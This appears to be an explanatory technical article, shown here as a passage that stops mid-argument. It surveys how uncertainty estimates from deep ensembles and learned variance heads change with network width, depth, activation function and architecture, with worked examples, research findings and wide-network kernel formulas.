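# How per-observation uncertainty estimates from ensembles and learned variance outputs depend on architecture and hyperparameters, and how to measure it

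## What is a per-observation uncertainty estimate, and what would it mean for one to be consistent?

A per-observation uncertainty estimate is a number that a predictive model gives for a single input to express how uncertain its prediction is. A model of exam results might predict a score of 70 for each of two students, with a standard deviation of 4 points for the first and 12 for the second. An error rate, by contrast, describes a model's performance over a whole test set. People use per-observation estimates to select cases for human review, choose which data to collect next and detect inputs unlike anything in the training set.

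An ordinary neural network that predicts a score does not output an uncertainty estimate. Developers usually obtain one either by training several networks and measuring how much their predictions differ, or by adding an output that learns to predict the variance. Either way, the estimate comes from what *FairlyUncertain* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2024) calls a learning pipeline, meaning the whole randomised training procedure, including its hyperparameters (settings, such as the depth of a network, that the developer fixes before training). Two pipelines can predict equally well and still give very different uncertainty estimates for the same student, because accuracy is measured without using those estimates.

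### Two ways to get the number

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out what became the standard ensemble recipe. A deep ensemble consists of several networks, five by default, with one architecture and one training set but different random seeds. The seed fixes the initial weights and the order in which training visits the examples, and that is enough for the networks to end up as different functions. If member $m$ of $M$ predicts $\mu_m(x)$ for input $x$, the ensemble's mean and standard deviation are

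$$\bar\mu(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m(x),\qquad s(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\big)^2}.$$

If the five members of an ensemble predict 68, 69, 70, 71 and 72, their predictions have a mean of 70 and a spread of about 1.4. If they predict 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, the mean is the same but the spread is ten times as large.

The other estimator is a variance head: the network outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and, beside it, a variance $\sigma^2(x)$. Training treats each observed outcome $y$ as a draw from a Gaussian with that mean and variance, and minimises

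$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2}+\frac{\big(y-\mu(x)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}.$$

Up to a constant, this is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), a loss that is low when the predicted distribution gives high probability to what happened. Increasing the variance shrinks the second term but raises the first. If a prediction misses by 2 points, the loss is 2.00 for a stated variance of 1 and 1.51 for a variance of 16. It reaches its minimum, 1.19, at a variance of 4, the squared miss. One outcome is very little evidence about the noise at its input, so the head has to pool misses across inputs that the network treats as similar, and which inputs those are depends on the network. The loss also has known instabilities in training.

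The two estimators combine. When every ensemble member has a variance head, the total predictive variance is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{average stated noise}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\big(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\big)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

If two ensemble members predict means of 10 and 14 and variances of 1 and 3, the noise term is 2 and the disagreement term is 4, for a total variance of 6. Leaving out the noise term is a common shortcut that makes the estimate worse. On a toy problem with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the disagreement among networks trained only on squared error gave worse uncertainty estimates than a learned variance.

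Two methods related to the ensemble appear throughout the literature. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout switches off random units of one network during both training and prediction, and takes the scatter of repeated predictions as the uncertainty. A variational Bayesian network learns a simple probability distribution over its weights instead of one value for each, and repeated draws of the weights produce the scatter. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), the ensemble usually has an advantage over both because separately trained networks reach distinct optima, while the other two methods stay around a single optimum and tend to understate the uncertainty.

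### Noise and ignorance

The two terms of the variance sum represent aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome itself, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model, and more data can reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster, who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% from so little data that the estimate itself is in doubt. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that high aleatoric uncertainty calls for richer data, not just more, while high epistemic uncertainty suggests that more examples from the same region would improve the model.

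For a classifier, the usual split runs through entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) when two classes share it evenly. With $p_m$ for the class probabilities from member $m$ and $\bar p$ for their average,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{expected member entropy}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

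Expected member entropy serves as the aleatoric part. Mutual information, the epistemic part, measures how much one would learn about the predicted class from being told which member made the prediction. It is zero when all members agree. Three ensembles of two members each, on a yes/no question, show how this works:

| Probability of "yes" from the two members | Total entropy | Expected member entropy | Mutual information | Standard deviation |
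|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

The average prediction is 0.5 in every row, so the total uncertainty is the same. The members in the first row are each fairly sure but contradict each other, while those in the last row agree that both outcomes are equally likely. From the first row to the second, the standard deviation falls by a factor of 4 and the mutual information by a factor of about 18, so the apparent size of a change in ensemble spread can differ between studies that report different measures.

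Researchers disagree about how far to trust the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic". Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can fall under either heading depending on the model class and the input features. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that the epistemic part is meant to measure how much uncertainty unlimited new data would remove, and that mutual information only estimates this quantity, sometimes very inaccurately. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for purely arithmetical reasons, a finite ensemble cannot produce every combination of the two parts. For example, five members that are each completely certain on a yes/no question can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so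 the total entropy can only be 0, 0.500 or 0.673. When total uncertainty is close to zero, the aleatoric part must exceed the epistemic part, whatever the members have learned.

A deep ensemble also varies only the seed, so it doesn't measure how the networks' predictions would change with a different sample of training data. Jain and Bates separated the two sources of uncertainty by resampling the training set as well. In their experiments, the seed accounted for most of the epistemic uncertainty, which may be why ensembles do as well as they do.

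### Accurate, calibrated, consistent

A model is calibrated if its stated uncertainty matches the spread of its errors. Among all students to whom it assigns a standard deviation near 10, the actual scores should scatter around the predictions with a standard deviation near 10, and the same should hold for every other value. Calibration differs from accuracy, which depends only on how close the predictions are to the actual scores, so a model can be accurate but badly calibrated, or well calibrated but inaccurate.

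Any check of calibration has to pool cases, because each student sits the exam once. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) describes versions of calibration that range from calibration on average over all inputs, through calibration within chosen groups, to calibration for each individual. We would like the last of these but can't verify it. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein explain why in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) with two imaginary worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, half of all days were chosen at random before time began, and rain is certain on those days and impossible on the rest. We couldn't tell the two worlds apart from any record of the weather. A calibrated model therefore has the averages right over some grouping of the cases, but as *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) notes, it can still be far from the truth for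 each individual in a group.

Rosenblatt and Witter's formal consistency axiom applies to each observation. It requires similar learning pipelines, given the same data, to produce similar uncertainty estimates for the same person. Consistency alone doesn't make an estimate useful, since a model that always returns an uncertainty of 0 is perfectly consistent. Calibration doesn't guarantee consistency, even when two models are calibrated against the same data.

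An invented population of students has four equally large groups, all with an expected score of 70. The output of pipeline A's fitted model depends on whether a student has a long commute but not on whether they have an evening job. The reverse is true for pipeline B's model.

| Group | True variance | Stated by A | Stated by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 | 36 | 36 |
| Long commute only (Ana) | 64 | 100 | 36 |
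| Evening job only (Ben) | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| Both | 136 | 100 | 100 |

Both pipelines predict 70 for everyone, so they are equally accurate. Among people to whom A assigns a variance of 36, the true variances average (8 + 64)/2 = 36. Among those to whom it assigns 100, they average (64 + 136)/2 = 100. B's variances also match the true averages, and the two pipelines have the same average NLL. Yet although Ana and Ben both have a true standard deviation of 8, A assigns 10 to Ana and 6 to Ben, and B does the reverse.

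Exam results from many students in Ana's position would show a variance of 64, which would refute both pipelines. Roth and colleagues prove a general result for predicted probabilities. They show that if two models disagree substantially over a large part of the population, their disagreement can be used to find a group whose measured average must contradict at least one of them. But someone has to check the outcomes, and the group has to be large enough to measure.

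There are real cases in medical prediction. They concern predicted risks, but a yes/no outcome with probability $p$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so when the risk changes, the uncertainty usually changes too. (A change from 0.4 to 0.6 is an exception.) *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) starts from a hospital with two disease predictors that are almost equally accurate but give vastly different probabilities for particular patients. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, found the same kind of disagreement in data on 6,087 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis. Two kinds of logistic regression and a neural network all reached an AUROC of 0.84, meaning that each ranked a random patient with thrombosis above a random patient without it 84% of the time. For one patient,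 the three models gave risks of 0.028, 0.011 and 0.012, which fall on both sides of the 0.02 threshold used in practice.

However, replacing a regression with a neural network is a bigger change than consistency is meant to cover. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, ran a closer test, because they also held the data and architecture fixed and changed only the seed, over 100 retrainings. On simulated data with 5,000 training cases, average accuracy was between 74.0% and 74.1% for every type of model they tried, but the neural networks' risk estimates for individuals were much less stable than those from logistic regression. Across their experiments, changing only the seed could shift a person's estimated risk about as much as drawing a new training sample.

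More data reduces at least the variation that comes from sampling. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) refitted a heart-attack mortality model on resampled data. With 500 patients, the refitted models gave someone with an original predicted risk of 0.2 risks from about 0 to 0.8. With 40,830 patients, the range was 0.15 to 0.25. The model's ability to rank patients looked stable even with 500 patients.

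### Decisions that rest on the single number

Most uses of an uncertainty estimate apply a threshold to it, so how a case is handled depends on which side of the threshold it falls. In breast screening, for example, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed that software decide the mammograms it is certain about and refer the others to a radiologist. The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI approach with uncertainty quantification for mammography reading* describes a later test of a similar scheme on 41,469 Dutch exams, in which two radiologists read every exam where the model was not confident. The scheme cut radiologists' workload by 38% with comparable recall and cancer detection rates, according to Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025).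 Healthcare in Europe shows the exam of a 52-year-old woman whose cancer the radiologists had caught and the AI would have missed under one version of the uncertainty score. Her result depended on her own score, and a pipeline with the same average performance might have put that score on the other side of the threshold.

In active learning, a developer buys labels a few at a time and uses the uncertainty estimates to choose which inputs to label. A common rule is to label the inputs with the highest mutual information. Total entropy would be a poor guide because it is the same whether two ensemble members predict 0.9 and 0.1 or both predict 0.5, and a label is expected to improve the model only in the first case, where the members disagree. If two pipelines rank the candidates differently, they collect different training sets, which makes their models diverge further.

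Developers also use the estimates to flag out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data. Calibration gives the least protection here, because a developer can check stated uncertainty only where outcomes exist, and Gillis and Trappenberg warn that good calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts behaviour when the data shift. Two pipelines whose estimates match on every familiar input may still disagree on an unfamiliar one.

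## How much do the estimates change with width, depth and activation function?

Researchers who say that uncertainty estimates depend on a network's architecture usually cite three works from 2017 and 2018. Only one of them was designed to compare architectures, and it measured average calibration.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained single image classifiers of different depths and widths. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, larger networks made fewer mistakes but were more overconfident, meaning that the average probability they gave to their chosen class exceeded their accuracy by a wider margin. As in the example of Ana and Ben, average calibration can't show whether two networks agree about a particular photograph. A single network's confidence is also a different quantity from an ensemble spread or a learned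 variance.

The other two works compared methods. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues varied the training loss and whether they used ensembles and adversarial training, which adds slightly altered inputs that raise the loss. For their toy regression problem, they used an architecture from earlier work without changing it. In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) proposed a network that outputs a distribution over class probabilities and tested it against an ordinary network and MC dropout.

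Guo and colleagues' finding about larger networks describes the networks of 2017 better than newer ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that newer image classifiers, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration worsened less with size than that of older designs. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) cites 2022 work by Tran and colleagues in which larger models generally gave better uncertainty estimates.

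### Width

Fellaji and Pennerath (*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, 2024) tested how ensemble spread changes with network size and training set size. They measured spread as mutual information divided by the logarithm of the number of classes, which ranges from 0 to 1. They expected ensembles of larger networks to disagree more, because a network with more parameters can fit the same data in more ways, and they expected more training data to reduce the disagreement.

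Their first experiment used ensembles of 10 ResNet18s (a standard 18-layer image classifier) trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in 10 classes. The spread rose as the training set grew to about a thousand images, then fell as it grew further. With a large training set, misclassified test images had clearly higher spread than correctly classified ones, so the spread helped to locate errors, but with a small training set the two groups had almost the same spread.

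Fellaji and Pennerath then varied width and the amount of training data together, in fully connected networks with two hidden layers. For each combination they trained an ensemble of 10 networks and a network with MC dropout (half of the hidden units off, 30 predictions per input). On MNIST (handwritten digits), wider networks had less spread at any given training-set size, with both methods. On CIFAR-10, the spread was highest along a diagonal from narrow networks with little data to wide networks with a lot of data. It was lower for wide networks with little data, where they had expected the most uncertainty. This is the "hole" in the paper's title. The wider networks were still somewhat more accurate than narrow ones at the same training-set size.

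The comparison between training-set sizes is complicated because every network made the same number of passes through its data, 100 on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10. If the batch size was also constant, a network with a hundredth of the data received about a hundredth of the weight updates. Some networks with little data may therefore agree because training hadn't changed them much. This can't explain the fall with width at a fixed training-set size, because those networks all received the same number of updates.

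The hole can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Fellaji and Pennerath tested the digit networks on clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, and the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers from SVHN. On MNIST, the unfamiliar images had a higher average spread at every setting, although for ensembles the gap narrowed as the networks grew wider. On CIFAR-10, detection worked well for wide networks with plenty of data, but the AUROC fell below 0.5 in the hole and for narrow networks with a lot of data. Those narrow networks had a low spread on familiar images, as expected, but an even lower one on house numbers. When the AUROC is below 0.5, sending the images with the highest spread to a reviewer tends to catch fewer unfamiliar ones than choosing images at random. The results are mostly heatmaps, which show where the spread falls but rarely exactly how much.

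Kirsch repeated the MNIST width experiment with ensembles of 10 networks and reported the numerical results. The narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the widest had 128 times as many units in each layer.

| Width | Accuracy on digits | Mutual information on digits | Mutual information on clothing | AUROC, clothing against digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 98.0% | 0.0397 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
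| ×4 | 98.6% | 0.0233 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| ×8 | 98.5% | 0.0182 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| ×32 | 98.7% | 0.0110 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| ×64 | 98.6% | 0.0104 | 0.114 | 0.848 |
| ×128 | 98.5% | 0.0096 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

The average mutual information on digits fell by a factor of 4.2 from the narrowest networks to the widest. Part of that drop could reflect the narrowest networks' lower accuracy, but mutual information still fell by a factor of 2.2 between ×4 and ×64, which both had 98.6% accuracy. Quadrupling the width beyond ×32 made little difference.

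The AUROC rose slightly as the spread shrank. Mutual information fell by only a factor of 2.1 on clothing, so the average clothing image went from 5.7 times the score of the average digit to 11.5 times. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the images, so it doesn't show whether a fixed threshold still works when the scores shrink. Suppose a developer flags every image with a score above 0.15. The average clothing image scores 0.228 with the narrowest ensemble and is flagged, but it scores 0.110 with the widest and is missed. The developer would have to reset the threshold to benefit from the wider ensemble's better ranking.

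### Regrouping the same networks

Changing the width changes the networks as well as their disagreement. In another experiment, Kirsch kept the networks fixed and changed only how they were grouped. Kirsch took 24 residual networks (deep networks whose layers add to their input instead of replacing it) trained on CIFAR-10 and measured the mutual information among them. Kirsch then averaged their predictions in pairs, measured the mutual information among the 12 pairs, and continued with larger groups until there were two groups of 12. The average of all 24 predictions is the same in every grouping, so neither the accuracy nor the total entropy can change. Yet as the groups grew, the mutual information on house numbers fell towards zero, and the AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs slowly declined.

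Simple arithmetic predicts a collapse. Suppose that for one image the predictions of separately trained networks have variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $M$ networks then has variance $\sigma^2/M$. If there are $S$ such averages, their mean squared distance from their own centre is, in expectation,

$$\frac{S-1}{S}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{M}=\frac{S-1}{24}\,\sigma^2,$$

because $S\times M=24$. That gives $\frac{23}{24}\sigma^2$ for 24 single networks and $\frac{1}{24}\sigma^2$ for two groups of 12, so the measured variance should fall by a factor of 23. Averaging within the groups contributes a factor of 12. The rest, a factor of about 2, comes from having so few groups to compare.

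Kirsch also ran a toy experiment that fixed the number of groups at 10, so that their number could not affect the result. Each group had from 1 to 64 small networks, which were fitted to four noisy points from a sine curve. Disagreement among the groups fell as the groups grew. It also fell among 10 random forests, which are averages of many decision trees, when the number of trees per forest rose from 1 to 64. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may average over its own parts in a similar way.

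### Depth

There is less evidence on depth. In an appendix to *Depth Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Antorán, Allingham and Hernández-Lobato (2020) trained ensembles of 20 networks with one, two or three hidden layers on five one-dimensional toy datasets, some of which had gaps between clusters of points. The spread of the networks' predictions grew with depth, both in the gaps and beyond the ends of the data. Antorán and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of functions that deeper networks can express, which lets the members' predictions differ more. The ensembles fitted all five datasets well, so poor fit is an unlikely explanation.

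The same change in depth affected other estimators differently. Beyond the ends of the data, the error bars from variational Bayesian networks seemed to grow with depth, while those from MC dropout shrank. In the gaps, neither method showed much uncertainty at any depth. Foong and colleagues had already proved that, with a single hidden layer, neither method can produce high uncertainty in a gap between two regions where its uncertainty is low. The dropout comparison is harder to interpret than the ensemble one because the shallower dropout networks underfitted the faster-varying curves.

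These results appear only as plots, and three hidden layers is very shallow by current standards. They do show that adding a layer can widen or narrow the error bars, depending on the estimator.

### Activation function

An activation function is the nonlinear function that each unit of a network applies to its input. The doctoral thesis *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) compared many activation functions in small Bayesian networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. It estimated uncertainty with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method that draws complete sets of weights in proportion to their plausibility given the data and a prior. Disagreement among the networks with these weights measures uncertainty in the same way as disagreement among ensemble members.

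In one task, Two Half Moons, the network has to separate two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. Klein labelled places with few training points nearby as unfamiliar and tested whether the mutual information was higher there.

| Activation function | Accuracy | AUROC for unfamiliar places |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 86.1% | 0.97 |
| SiLU | 90.0% | 0.86 |
| ReLU | 89.7% | 0.86 |
| Tanh | 90.2% | 0.75 |
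| Sigmoid | 90.5% | 0.48 |

The sigmoid had the highest accuracy of the ten functions in this test and the lowest AUROC, so choosing by accuracy would have selected the worst detector. The sigmoid flattens out for large positive and negative inputs, and its networks stayed confident far from the training data. The sine had the highest AUROC but the lowest accuracy. The accuracies of the other nine functions were within one percentage point of each other, but their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.87.

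The ordering was different on Noisy Sine, a one-dimensional regression problem with gaps in the data, on which Klein tested 27 activation functions. The sigmoid had the smallest prediction error and an AUROC of 0.98, and its uncertainty grew smoothly with distance from the data. Tanhshrink's uncertainty had the highest correlation with the sparsity of the training data, at 0.97, but was clearly too small in the gaps.

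The ranking also changed with the estimator. Klein repeated Two Half Moons with variational inference, which takes much less computation than sampling. A variant of ReLU that halves negative inputs fell from second to eighth among the ten functions, and its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.52. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, rose from sixth to first. The test used Bayesian networks on small problems, and it is an open question how strongly the same substitutions would affect a deep ensemble. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust general advice about which activation function gives reliable uncertainty estimates.

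### Architecture family

Klein also compared two kinds of network on images. Both used variational inference and were trained on clean and ambiguous digits, with clothing as the unfamiliar material. A fully connected network with one hidden layer of 100 units reached an accuracy of 96.6% and an AUROC of 0.75, while LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, reached 97.9% and 0.93. In this test, changing the estimator affected AUROC more than changing the architecture did. A fully connected network of the same size reached an AUROC of 0.99 and an accuracy of 95.8% when its weights were sampled instead of fitted by variational inference.

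A more extreme case comes from graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected items such as the sensors on a road network. In the common message-passing design, each layer updates an item by combining its features with those of its neighbours. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) trained five-member ensembles of such networks on eight datasets, and the members barely disagreed on any of them. In regression, the disagreement term of the variance was well below the average predicted noise, whereas Kendall and Gal had found it to be about five times the noise for images.

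The ensembles therefore gained little over single networks. Vieira and colleagues measured the gain as the extra probability that an ensemble gives to the observed outcomes. On image benchmarks it is roughly 20%. On the graph datasets it was below 1% for classification and typically about 5% for regression, and at most 14%. Most of the regression gain came from slightly better mean predictions. When the researchers kept the ensemble's mean but took the variance from one randomly chosen member, the NLL barely changed on two of the three regression datasets they examined. Ten members gave nearly the same results as five.

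The failure was worse on a road dataset. An ensemble predicted traffic speeds with a typical error of 13.6, against 16.4 for a baseline that predicted the same mean and variance for every sensor. But the ensemble's NLL was 2.39, much worse than the baseline's 1.37, because its predicted uncertainty was far too low. A variational Bayesian version of the graph network had nearly the same prediction error, 13.4, and an NLL of 1.32. It also had half as many units per hidden layer, so the estimator wasn't the only difference.

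Vieira and colleagues also checked whether the members had learned the same weights. Averaging the members' weights into one network generally gave worse results than a single member, so the members had evidently learned different weights that compute almost the same function.

To explain the agreement, they prove a bound for predictions about individual items, or nodes. It starts from a measure of roughness called the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring predictions:

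$$\mathcal{E}(f)=\sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j}(f_i-f_j)^2.$$

Let $\rho$ be an upper limit on the members' average energy, and let $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ be the smallest energy that any set of predictions can have while matching the training labels. If every member fits those labels exactly, the variance among members, added up over all nodes, satisfies

$$V\le\frac{\rho-\mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

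Here $\lambda$ depends only on the graph and on which nodes have labels. It is small when some nodes are poorly connected to labelled ones. A more general version of the theorem allows for errors on the training labels.

For example, suppose three sensors sit in a row along a road. The outer two have recorded speeds of 60 and 80, and the members must predict the middle one. The smoothest prediction is 70, with energy $10^2+10^2=200$. If one member predicts 65 and another predicts 75, each has energy $5^2+15^2=250$. For this graph $\lambda=2$, so the upper bound on the variance is $(250-200)/2=25$, which equals the variance of 65 and 75. With nine unlabelled sensors between the outer two, $\lambda$ would be about 0.098, and the bound on the total variance across the nine would be about 20 times as large for the same spare energy.

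Message passing tends to make neighbouring predictions similar, which keeps $\rho$ low and limits how much the ensemble members can disagree. The theorem doesn't guarantee a low $\rho$, because $\rho$ depends on the trained weights. The dataset with the 14% gain fits this explanation, because neighbouring nodes there often have different values and a good model has to make rougher predictions.

The benchmark compares graph networks on graph data with image networks on images, so it can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the task. Vieira and colleagues separated the two in a small demonstration, training ensembles on a chain of 100 nodes with labels at a few of them. All the networks fitted the labels exactly. Between the labels, members of a fully connected ensemble, which ignores the links between nodes, disagreed freely. Graph networks disagreed more smoothly, and the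 deeper ones hardly at all. Depth reduced disagreement in these graph networks but increased it in Antorán and colleagues' fully connected networks.

Sharma, Ghasemigol and Motai (2026), in *Architecture-Adaptive Uncertainty Fusion for Deepfake Detection*, compared eleven backbones (the large pretrained networks on which developers build image classifiers), including convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids. They trained all eleven with the same recipe to recognise manipulated faces, then computed the correlation between each backbone's uncertainty estimates and its errors. This correlation reflects how useful the estimates are for finding mistakes, but it doesn't show whether they are too large or too small.

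Across the backbones, the correlation between estimated uncertainty and error ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 with MC dropout and from 0.40 to 0.46 with five-member ensembles. It varied much more, from −0.28 to 0.41, for an estimate based on how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. On some backbones, the model was less likely to be wrong about images with higher uncertainty by this last estimate.

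Much of the range for MC dropout may be due to chance. Sharma and colleagues used a single seed for eight of the eleven backbones. On the other three, they tracked two dropout-based scores over five seeds, and these varied by 13% and 17%. If the correlations in the comparison also vary by 13% from seed to seed, those for eleven backbones with no real difference between them would typically span about 0.15, roughly the range observed. The narrower range for ensembles suggests that averaging over seeds removes some of this noise.

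### How the results compare

Few of these comparisons hold accuracy fixed, and they measure different things. Apart from toy-problem plots, they report test-set averages or scores for ranking, so they don't show how much the estimate for a single input changes with the architecture.

| Setting varied | Estimator | Direction | Size of change | Accuracy held fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width ×1 to ×128, MNIST (Kirsch) | Ensemble of 10 | Spread falls, detection improves slightly | Factor of 4.2 on digits and 2.1 on clothing; AUROC from 0.824 to 0.848 | Nearly; at equal accuracy (×4 and ×64) the factor on digits is 2.2 |
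| Width, CIFAR-10 with little data (Fellaji and Pennerath) | Ensemble of 10 and MC dropout | Spread falls for wide networks | Heatmaps only; AUROC below 0.5 in two regions | No; wider networks somewhat more accurate |
| Group size 1 to 12, same 24 networks (Kirsch) | Mutual information among groups | Falls, detection worsens slightly | Towards zero | Yes, exactly |
| Depth 1 to 3, toy data (Antorán and colleagues) | Ensemble of 20 | Spread rises | Plots only | Good fit throughout |
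| Depth 1 to 3, toy data (Antorán and colleagues) | MC dropout | Error bars beyond the data shrink | Plots only | No; shallow networks underfit some curves |
| Depth of graph network, chain of 100 nodes (Vieira and colleagues) | Ensemble | Spread falls | Plot only | Exact fit to the labels |
| Activation function, Two Half Moons (Klein) | Sampled Bayesian network | Depends on the task | AUROC from 0.48 to 0.97 | Nearly; within one point without the sine, with AUROC from 0.48 to 0.87 |
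| Fully connected or convolutional, digits (Klein) | Variational Bayesian network | Detection better with convolutions | AUROC 0.75 and 0.93 | Nearly; 96.6% and 97.9% |
| Graph networks or image networks (Vieira and colleagues) | Ensemble of 5 for graphs | Far less disagreement on graphs | Disagreement-to-noise ratio well below 1, against about 5 | No; different tasks |
| Eleven image backbones (Sharma and colleagues) | MC dropout and ensemble of 5 | No single direction | Correlation with errors 0.29 to 0.44 and 0.40 to 0.46 | No; one training recipe, accuracy free to vary |

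## Why does ensemble disagreement depend on the architecture?

The members of an ensemble start from different random weights and train on the same data. Training makes them agree at the training inputs. At any other input, some of their initial disagreement remains. The architecture determines how much, because it determines how far the network generalises from the training inputs to that one. For very wide networks, an exact formula gives the remaining disagreement.

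### The variance of a very wide ensemble

The formula uses two kernels, which are functions that take two inputs and return a number for how closely the network links them. With $f_0$ for the untrained network and $\theta$ for its weights, they are

$$K(x,x')=\mathbb{E}\big[f_0(x)f_0(x')\big],\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

$K$ is the covariance, across random seeds, of the untrained outputs at $x$ and $x'$. If $K$ is high, a network that starts with a high output at $x'$ probably starts with a high output at $x$ too. The neural tangent kernel, $\Theta$, measures how much a small training step that corrects the output at $x'$ also moves the output at $x$. In an ordinary network, $\Theta$ differs between seeds and changes during training. As the network gets wider, $\Theta$ approaches a function that is the same for every seed and stays fixed during training.

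Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, used this to solve the training process exactly for squared error. Let $X$ be the training inputs and $Y$ their observed outcomes. Training removes the initial errors $Y-f_0(X)$, and each correction carries over to $x$ with a weight that depends on $\Theta$:

$$f(x)=f_0(x)+a(x)\big(Y-f_0(X)\big),\qquad a(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}.$$

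Rearranging gives

$$f(x)=\underbrace{a(x)\,Y}_{\text{same for every seed}}+\underbrace{f_0(x)-a(x)f_0(X)}_{\text{different for each seed}}.$$

The part that differs is the initial output at $x$, minus the network's reconstruction of it from the initial outputs at the training inputs. Its variance across seeds is the square of the ensemble spread:

$$V(x)=K(x,x)-2\,\Theta(x,X)\Theta(X,X)^{-1}K(X,x)+\Theta(x,X)\Theta(X,X)^{-1}K(X,X)\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\Theta(X,x).$$

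At a training input, the reconstruction is perfect and the variance is zero. Far from the data, the reconstruction may be poor, and most of the initial variance $K(x,x)$ remains. The formula does not include the outcomes $Y$, so in this limit, for each student, an ensemble trained on exam scores would have the same spread as one trained on random numbers with the same training inputs. The spread depends only on the inputs and the two kernels, and the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights determine the kernels.

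Lee and colleagues checked the formula on 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units each, trained on 128 examples. The mean and variance of the networks' outputs followed the calculated values closely throughout training.

### How depth and activation function enter

Both kernels build up layer by layer. Let $\phi$ be the activation function, $\phi'$ its derivative, and $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ the scaled variances of the initial weights and biases. Each hidden layer updates the kernels by

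$$K_{\text{new}}=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(z)\phi(z')\big],\qquad \Theta_{\text{new}}=K_{\text{new}}+\sigma_w^2\,\Theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(z)\phi'(z')\big],$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are Gaussian variables with the covariances given by the old $K$. Changing the activation function changes the two expectations, and adding a layer applies the update once more.

A small example, calculated here from these rules and not taken from any of the papers, shows the effect. There are no biases and only one training point. The test point is at right angles to it, and both have length 1. Suppose first that only the last layer trains. Then $\Theta=K$, and the fraction of the initial variance that remains at the test point is $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the untrained outputs at the two points. For ReLU, each hidden layer turns a correlation $u$ into

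$$\frac{1}{\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-u^2}+u\,(\pi-\arccos u)\Big).$$

The inputs have a correlation of 0. One layer raises it to $1/\pi\approx0.32$, so the remaining fraction is $1-0.32^2\approx0.90$. More layers raise the correlation further. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with all layers training, which requires the full formula.

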